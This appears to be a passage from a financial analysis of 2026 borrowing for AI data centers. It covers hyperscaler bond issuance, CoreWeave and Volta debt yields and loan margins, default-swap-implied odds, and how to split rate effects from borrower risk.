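June, the busiest month in Morgan Stanley's count, could belong in either column of the top row. Early that month, the developer Applied Digital sold $1.59 billion of junk bonds at 7% for a data center that CoreWeave will use. A similar deal in November 2025 cost 10%, according to *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months* (Stan, 2026). By early July, Papai, the Goldman trader, was warning that $75 billion of AI bonds in a month had left the market struggling and that another $25 billion would now be enough to strain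 it. 华尔街见闻 reported that in one week the spread on ten-year bonds widened by 12 basis points for Alphabet and 16 for Meta, compared with 2 for the investment-grade average.

The September pause is easier to interpret, at least for the hyperscalers. Their spreads had fallen from their July peak, so they stopped when borrowing was cheaper than it had been in the summer, which suggests they were waiting.

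### What lenders charged in the autumn

By late October, at least 18 data center financings in the junk bond and leveraged loan markets yielded 10% or more, according to 金融界. CoreWeave was the most closely watched borrower, and *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* (Phillips and Peck, 2026) describes it as a canary in the coal mine for the AI trade. The bonds CoreWeave sold in June at 9.675% yielded about 15% by October 16, according to *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (EconoTimes, 2026).

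Investors holding the bonds bore the loss from that jump, and CoreWeave's interest payments on them stayed the same. These are probably the 2032 bonds with a 9.625% coupon, in which case a 15% yield means they were worth about 80 cents on the dollar. CoreWeave pays more only when it borrows again. Each $1 billion borrowed at 15% instead of 9.675% would cost it an extra $53 million a year.

Volta, the neocloud behind October's only leveraged AI deal, did have to pay the new prices. It sought $5 billion over six years, mostly to buy about 36,000 Nvidia chips for a site in Norway where Anthropic has agreed to use the computing power. JPMorgan and Goldman underwrote only $1.3 billion, promising to keep whatever they could not sell. That part of the loan provides cash collateral for guarantees on the data center lease. They offered the other $3.7 billion, for the chips, without that promise. The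 yield was between 11.21% and 11.75%. DiMauro and Hoffman (2026), in *Volta’s $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check*, took the terms as a sign that lenders were skittish, which seems fair given that the startup was founded the same year and the loan has no credit rating.

Among highly rated companies, the clearest evidence of strain is weaker demand for AI bonds than for other bonds. KSL's *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt*, a Reuters report from September, says the insurance broker Aon drew $65 billion of orders for a $13.5 billion financing, nearly five times what it needed. But Alphabet, a much stronger company, had to offer buyers a large concession on its August sale. AI-related issuers paid a spread of about 115 basis points, compared with 78 for the whole investment-grade market.

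Many funds limit how much of any one company's debt they can hold, and some were close to those limits once they counted related vehicles. That left them little room to buy more, even though investors were not expecting Alphabet to default. For example, if a $100 billion fund can put 3% of its money, or $3 billion, into Meta debt, and it owns $2 billion of Meta's own bonds and $800 million of the Beignet bonds that depend on Meta's rent, it can buy only $200 million more, however safe its managers think Meta is.

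### How much of the rise came from interest rates

All borrowers were paying higher interest rates by autumn. The ten-year Treasury yield was about 5.3% in early October, the highest since 2002, as 许 reported in *CDS集体狂飙、“SpaceX们”仍在疯狂借钱！AI债务狂潮还能坚持多久？*. It had been about 4% a year earlier and 4.2% at the start of 2026.

The tables in news reports rarely remove this general rise, but a rough split is possible.

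| Debt | Period | Rise in yield | Roughly due to interest rates | Roughly due to the borrower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment-grade technology bonds | year to late October | 1.4 points | 1.0 to 1.3 | 0.1 to 0.4 |
| Top-rated data center bonds | January to October | about 2 points | about 1.1 | about 0.9 |
| CoreWeave's June bonds | June to mid-October | 5.3 points | at most 1 | more than 4 |

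The estimate for CoreWeave assumes that investment-grade bonds lost 4% in the third quarter. An index of these bonds typically loses about 7% when yields rise by one percentage point, so after allowing for interest received, yields must have risen by roughly three-quarters of a point. In mid-October the average junk bond yielded 8.41%, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave's High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026). That was an 18-month high but still more than six points below CoreWeave's yield. Investors were treating CoreWeave much like CCC borrowers, which are near the bottom of the rating scale and whose spreads had just passed 1,000 basis points.

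Higher interest rates explain most of the increase for the technology giants but little of it for CoreWeave. Record-low bond prices can be a misleading sign of strain. Beignet's bonds fell to a record low in October, but they mature in 2049, and long bonds lose the most value when rates rise.

In one week in mid-October, investment-grade yields fell by 22 basis points while JPMorgan's measure of hyperscaler spreads widened by 12 basis points, to 148, according to 华尔街见闻. Lenders were demanding a larger premium from hyperscalers even as borrowing costs in general fell.

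Loans are easier to split because lenders quote them as a benchmark rate plus a margin.

| Loan in 2026 | Margin over the benchmark |
|---|---|
| March: CoreWeave, $8.5 billion, rated A3 by Moody's | 2.25 points |
| July: CoreWeave, $2.6 billion | 5.5 points |
| October: Volta, $5 billion, unrated | 6.25 to 6.5 points |
| November: CoreWeave, $4.3 billion, tied to a Meta contract | 3.25 points, while still on offer |

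Volta also sold its loan at 97 to 98 cents on the dollar. Spread over four years, a common convention, that discount adds half to three-quarters of a percentage point a year. So about 7 points of Volta's roughly 11.5% yield paid lenders for the company's own risk, and the other 4.5 were the benchmark rate. CoreWeave's July loan was first offered at a margin of 4.25 to 4.5 points, which had to be raised during the sale before investors would take it.

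The effects of interest rates and AI risk can't be fully separated, because AI borrowing may itself be pushing up interest rates. Rich Privorotsky of Goldman argued that AI borrowers were competing with governments and everyone else for the same savings, according to 董 in *SpaceX、博通、甲骨文密集天量发债！美国债市“挤爆了*. Someone who buys a Microsoft bond may well have bought a Treasury otherwise. But the market also expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates almost four more times, which was another good reason for Treasury yields to be high.

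### What default insurance can and cannot show

Many of the alarming numbers in October came from credit default swaps (CDS), contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. Oracle's CDS reached a record 261 basis points and Broadcom's a record 136, according to 金融界's *近5000亿美元新债压顶，科技巨头AI基建融资引发违约担忧* (2026). At 261 basis points, insuring $10 million of Oracle's debt cost $261,000 a year. SpaceX's CDS stood at 197, up from about 110 in June.

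Traders convert these prices into odds of default. If lenders would recover 40% of their money, the usual assumption, the yearly chance is the price divided by the 60% they would lose:

2.61% ÷ 0.60 ≈ 4.35% a year

1 − (1 − 0.0435)⁵ ≈ 20% over five years

Reports that Oracle had a one-in-five chance of default came from this calculation. CoreWeave's swaps cost about 1,200 basis points in mid-October, according to Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (2026), quoting Reuters. The same calculation gives CoreWeave a two-in-three chance of default.

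These odds are almost certainly too high as forecasts. Sellers of the insurance charge extra for taking the risk, and banks that have lent heavily to Oracle may buy protection at almost any price so they can keep lending. Torsten Slok, chief economist at Apollo, argued that dealers didn't explain the repricing, because swaps on banks had barely moved. He concluded that "what the market is repricing is hyperscaler credit fundamentals", according to Chief Investment Officer's *How AI Debt Issuance Is Reshaping the Corporate Bond Market*. That doesn't quite follow, because steady prices for bank swaps rule out a problem across the whole swap market, but lenders could still be rushing to hedge a few technology companies. JPMorgan found that the hyperscalers' average credit rating had risen slightly in 2026 even as their debt grew.

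### Too much AI debt, or just a bad year for bonds

Morgan Stanley argued in early October that the economy and interest rates, rather than excess supply, were the biggest test for investment-grade credit before the end of the year. It reasoned that savers might pull money out of bond funds because investment-grade bonds had lost 3% so far in 2026. The funds would then have to sell bonds, and spreads would widen even for companies with no link to AI.

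The bank was also comfortable with the largest borrowers. The high-quality hyperscalers' debt was 1.3 times their annual earnings, or 0.4 times after subtracting their cash, according to 高. In July the bank had put hyperscaler leverage at 1.8 times, double what it had been less than a year earlier. The 1.3 figure probably leaves out Oracle and SpaceX. If so, it describes Alphabet fairly but not the group as a whole. Still, the bank's claim was about the whole investment-grade market over three months, and the evidence mostly supports it. Goldman found that investment-grade spreads had barely moved since early September.

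The pessimists were worried about a longer period and weaker deals. Tucker Roberts, an analyst at the trading firm Citadel Securities, pointed out that neoclouds and developers can borrow because a few strong companies sign their leases or guarantee their debts. He expected it would eventually become hard to find investors who want more risk tied to those same companies, though Citadel did not predict a credit crunch. Steven Kohlenstein, a portfolio manager at T. Rowe Price, similarly warned that debts spread across many issuers and structures could all depend on one investment cycle.

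After a trip to the San Francisco Bay Area, the credit investment firm Diameter Capital Partners doubted that the technology industry could count on unlimited debt for a $5.5 trillion buildout. Its managing partners told investors that not every business model was sound. Armen Panossian, co-chief executive of the credit investor Oaktree, said the firm had become very cautious about the structure and quality of data center deals. He listed construction delays, permits, power supply and changing technology among the risks. He took the wider spreads as a sign that investors either could take on little more of this debt or were worried about something they could not yet see.

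There was some hard evidence of weak deals. In September Oracle gave notice of force majeure, a claim that events beyond its control excused it from its obligations, and sought to delay payments on a large, late New Mexico data center. One hedge fund turned down a deal because the customer could end the contract after a three-month delay. A lawyer who works on such financings had seen contracts that allowed this after 180 days. Lenders relying on a hyperscaler's rent for repayment had to check what would happen if the building was late.

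An executive at a large European bank said the bank was nearing its limit on lending to the sector, and that selling loans or passing on their risk could take five months. In a survey months earlier by the insurance broker Willis Towers Watson, some insurers that normally take on part of this risk said they were at or near their limits.

Each side has something to gain from its view. Morgan Stanley sells AI debt, while Diameter and Oaktree buy debt and do better if new deals have to offer higher yields. But the two sides were mostly answering different questions. Investment-grade credit could easily hold up until December while the supply of willing guarantors and buyers dwindles over several years.

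In July, Goldman's credit strategist Lynam calculated that hyperscalers could add about $510 billion of debt before their share of the market matched that of the big US banks. The core four and Oracle have since sold at least $100 billion of bonds. In September, according to KSL, Goldman forecast that hyperscalers would add another $420 billion in 2027, and by November it had raised that forecast to $440 billion. Either amount would use up the rest of the $510 billion by the end of 2027. Investors could still lend beyond the banks' level, but they would probably want higher yields to do so.

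### What happened in November

The strongest borrowers raised money easily. Papai thought $25 billion would strain the market, yet the core four and Oracle sold $67 billion of bonds in about a week from October 29. They may have paid somewhat higher interest than they wanted, but they could afford it. The 37-basis-point gap between AI issuers and the wider market in September comes to about $93 million a year on a $25 billion sale. John Queen, a portfolio manager at Capital Group, asked whether a company expecting returns of 30% to 50% on AI would care about paying an extra half or full percentage point. If not, higher spreads will do little to slow the borrowing.

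CoreWeave's 2032 bond yielded more than 16% on November 6, according to *What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt* (Owen, 2026). The paper cites a CNBC report linking the rise in yield to new political obstacles for data centers.

But at the end of the month, CoreWeave was marketing the $4.3 billion loan tied to its Meta contract at just 3.25 percentage points over the benchmark, according to Voltgrid News' *CoreWeave Reportedly Markets $4.3B GPU Loan Tied to Meta Contract* (2026). With a benchmark near 4.5%, the rate would be a little under 8%, about half the yield on the company's bonds. Collateral explains some of the difference, and investors had not yet accepted the terms, but a gap that large is hard to explain without Meta. Lenders were still willing to finance CoreWeave's chips if they could rely on Meta for the money. This supports both Morgan Stanley's view that capital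 was available and Citadel's worry about who was backing the debt.

Lenders had become much more selective by November, but the month's evidence did not show that they had reached their limit as a whole. For a neocloud without a strong customer, the difference may not matter much. James Martin, a credit strategist at the bank SMBC, said of projects further from completion, "There is still a price." But few data centers are likely to earn enough to pay 16%.

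### Which measure suits which question

| Question | Best measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How much new debt do investors have to buy? | issuance | treats a two-year bond like a 40-year one |
| How much have companies added to their debts? | net borrowing | rarely published |
| Can they repay what they owe? | debt outstanding | needs earnings and repayment dates beside it |
| Who could lose money in a downturn? | off-balance-sheet commitments | many overlap with debt or never fall due |
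| Are lenders near their limit? | spreads, demand for new bonds and failed deals | private loans often have no public price |

A bond investor worried about supply should look at issuance in the markets where they buy. Adam Crook, a Goldman strategist, counted more than $575 billion of AI-related debt issued worldwide by early October, with hyperscalers responsible for only 40%. A fund limited to investment-grade dollar bonds doesn't buy most of the rest. Maturity also matters, because a long bond loses much more value if spreads widen. When Goldman weighted bonds by their sensitivity to spreads, the hyperscalers and three chipmakers made up 9% of the dollar investment-grade index. The core four and Oracle made up 4% by value. The two figures cover different companies, so maturity explains only part of the gap.

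Net borrowing is better than gross borrowing for judging whether companies are taking on too much debt. JPMorgan put the increase in hyperscalers' debt at $117 billion in 2026, about half the value of the bonds Goldman had counted by October. These companies have little old debt to refinance, so the gap is probably there because JPMorgan used balance sheets from earlier in the year, which can greatly understate what a fast-growing borrower now owes.

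The same problem affects debt outstanding. CoreWeave reported $35.6 billion of debt at the end of June, while the data company LSEG put it at about $50 billion in October. Either figure is more useful with a repayment schedule, because a company that owes a modest amount can still fail if too much of it comes due in a bad year. Some chip SPVs use short-term bank loans to finance leases of 15 to 19 years. Those loans will need replacing between 2028 and 2032, at whatever rate lenders then charge.

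Commitments show which companies would have to pay in a downturn if a weaker one could not, but lenders cannot count on receiving the total. If a tenant uses its right to leave a late project, the commitment shrinks just when the lender needs it, and the loss moves from the hyperscaler to whoever financed the building.
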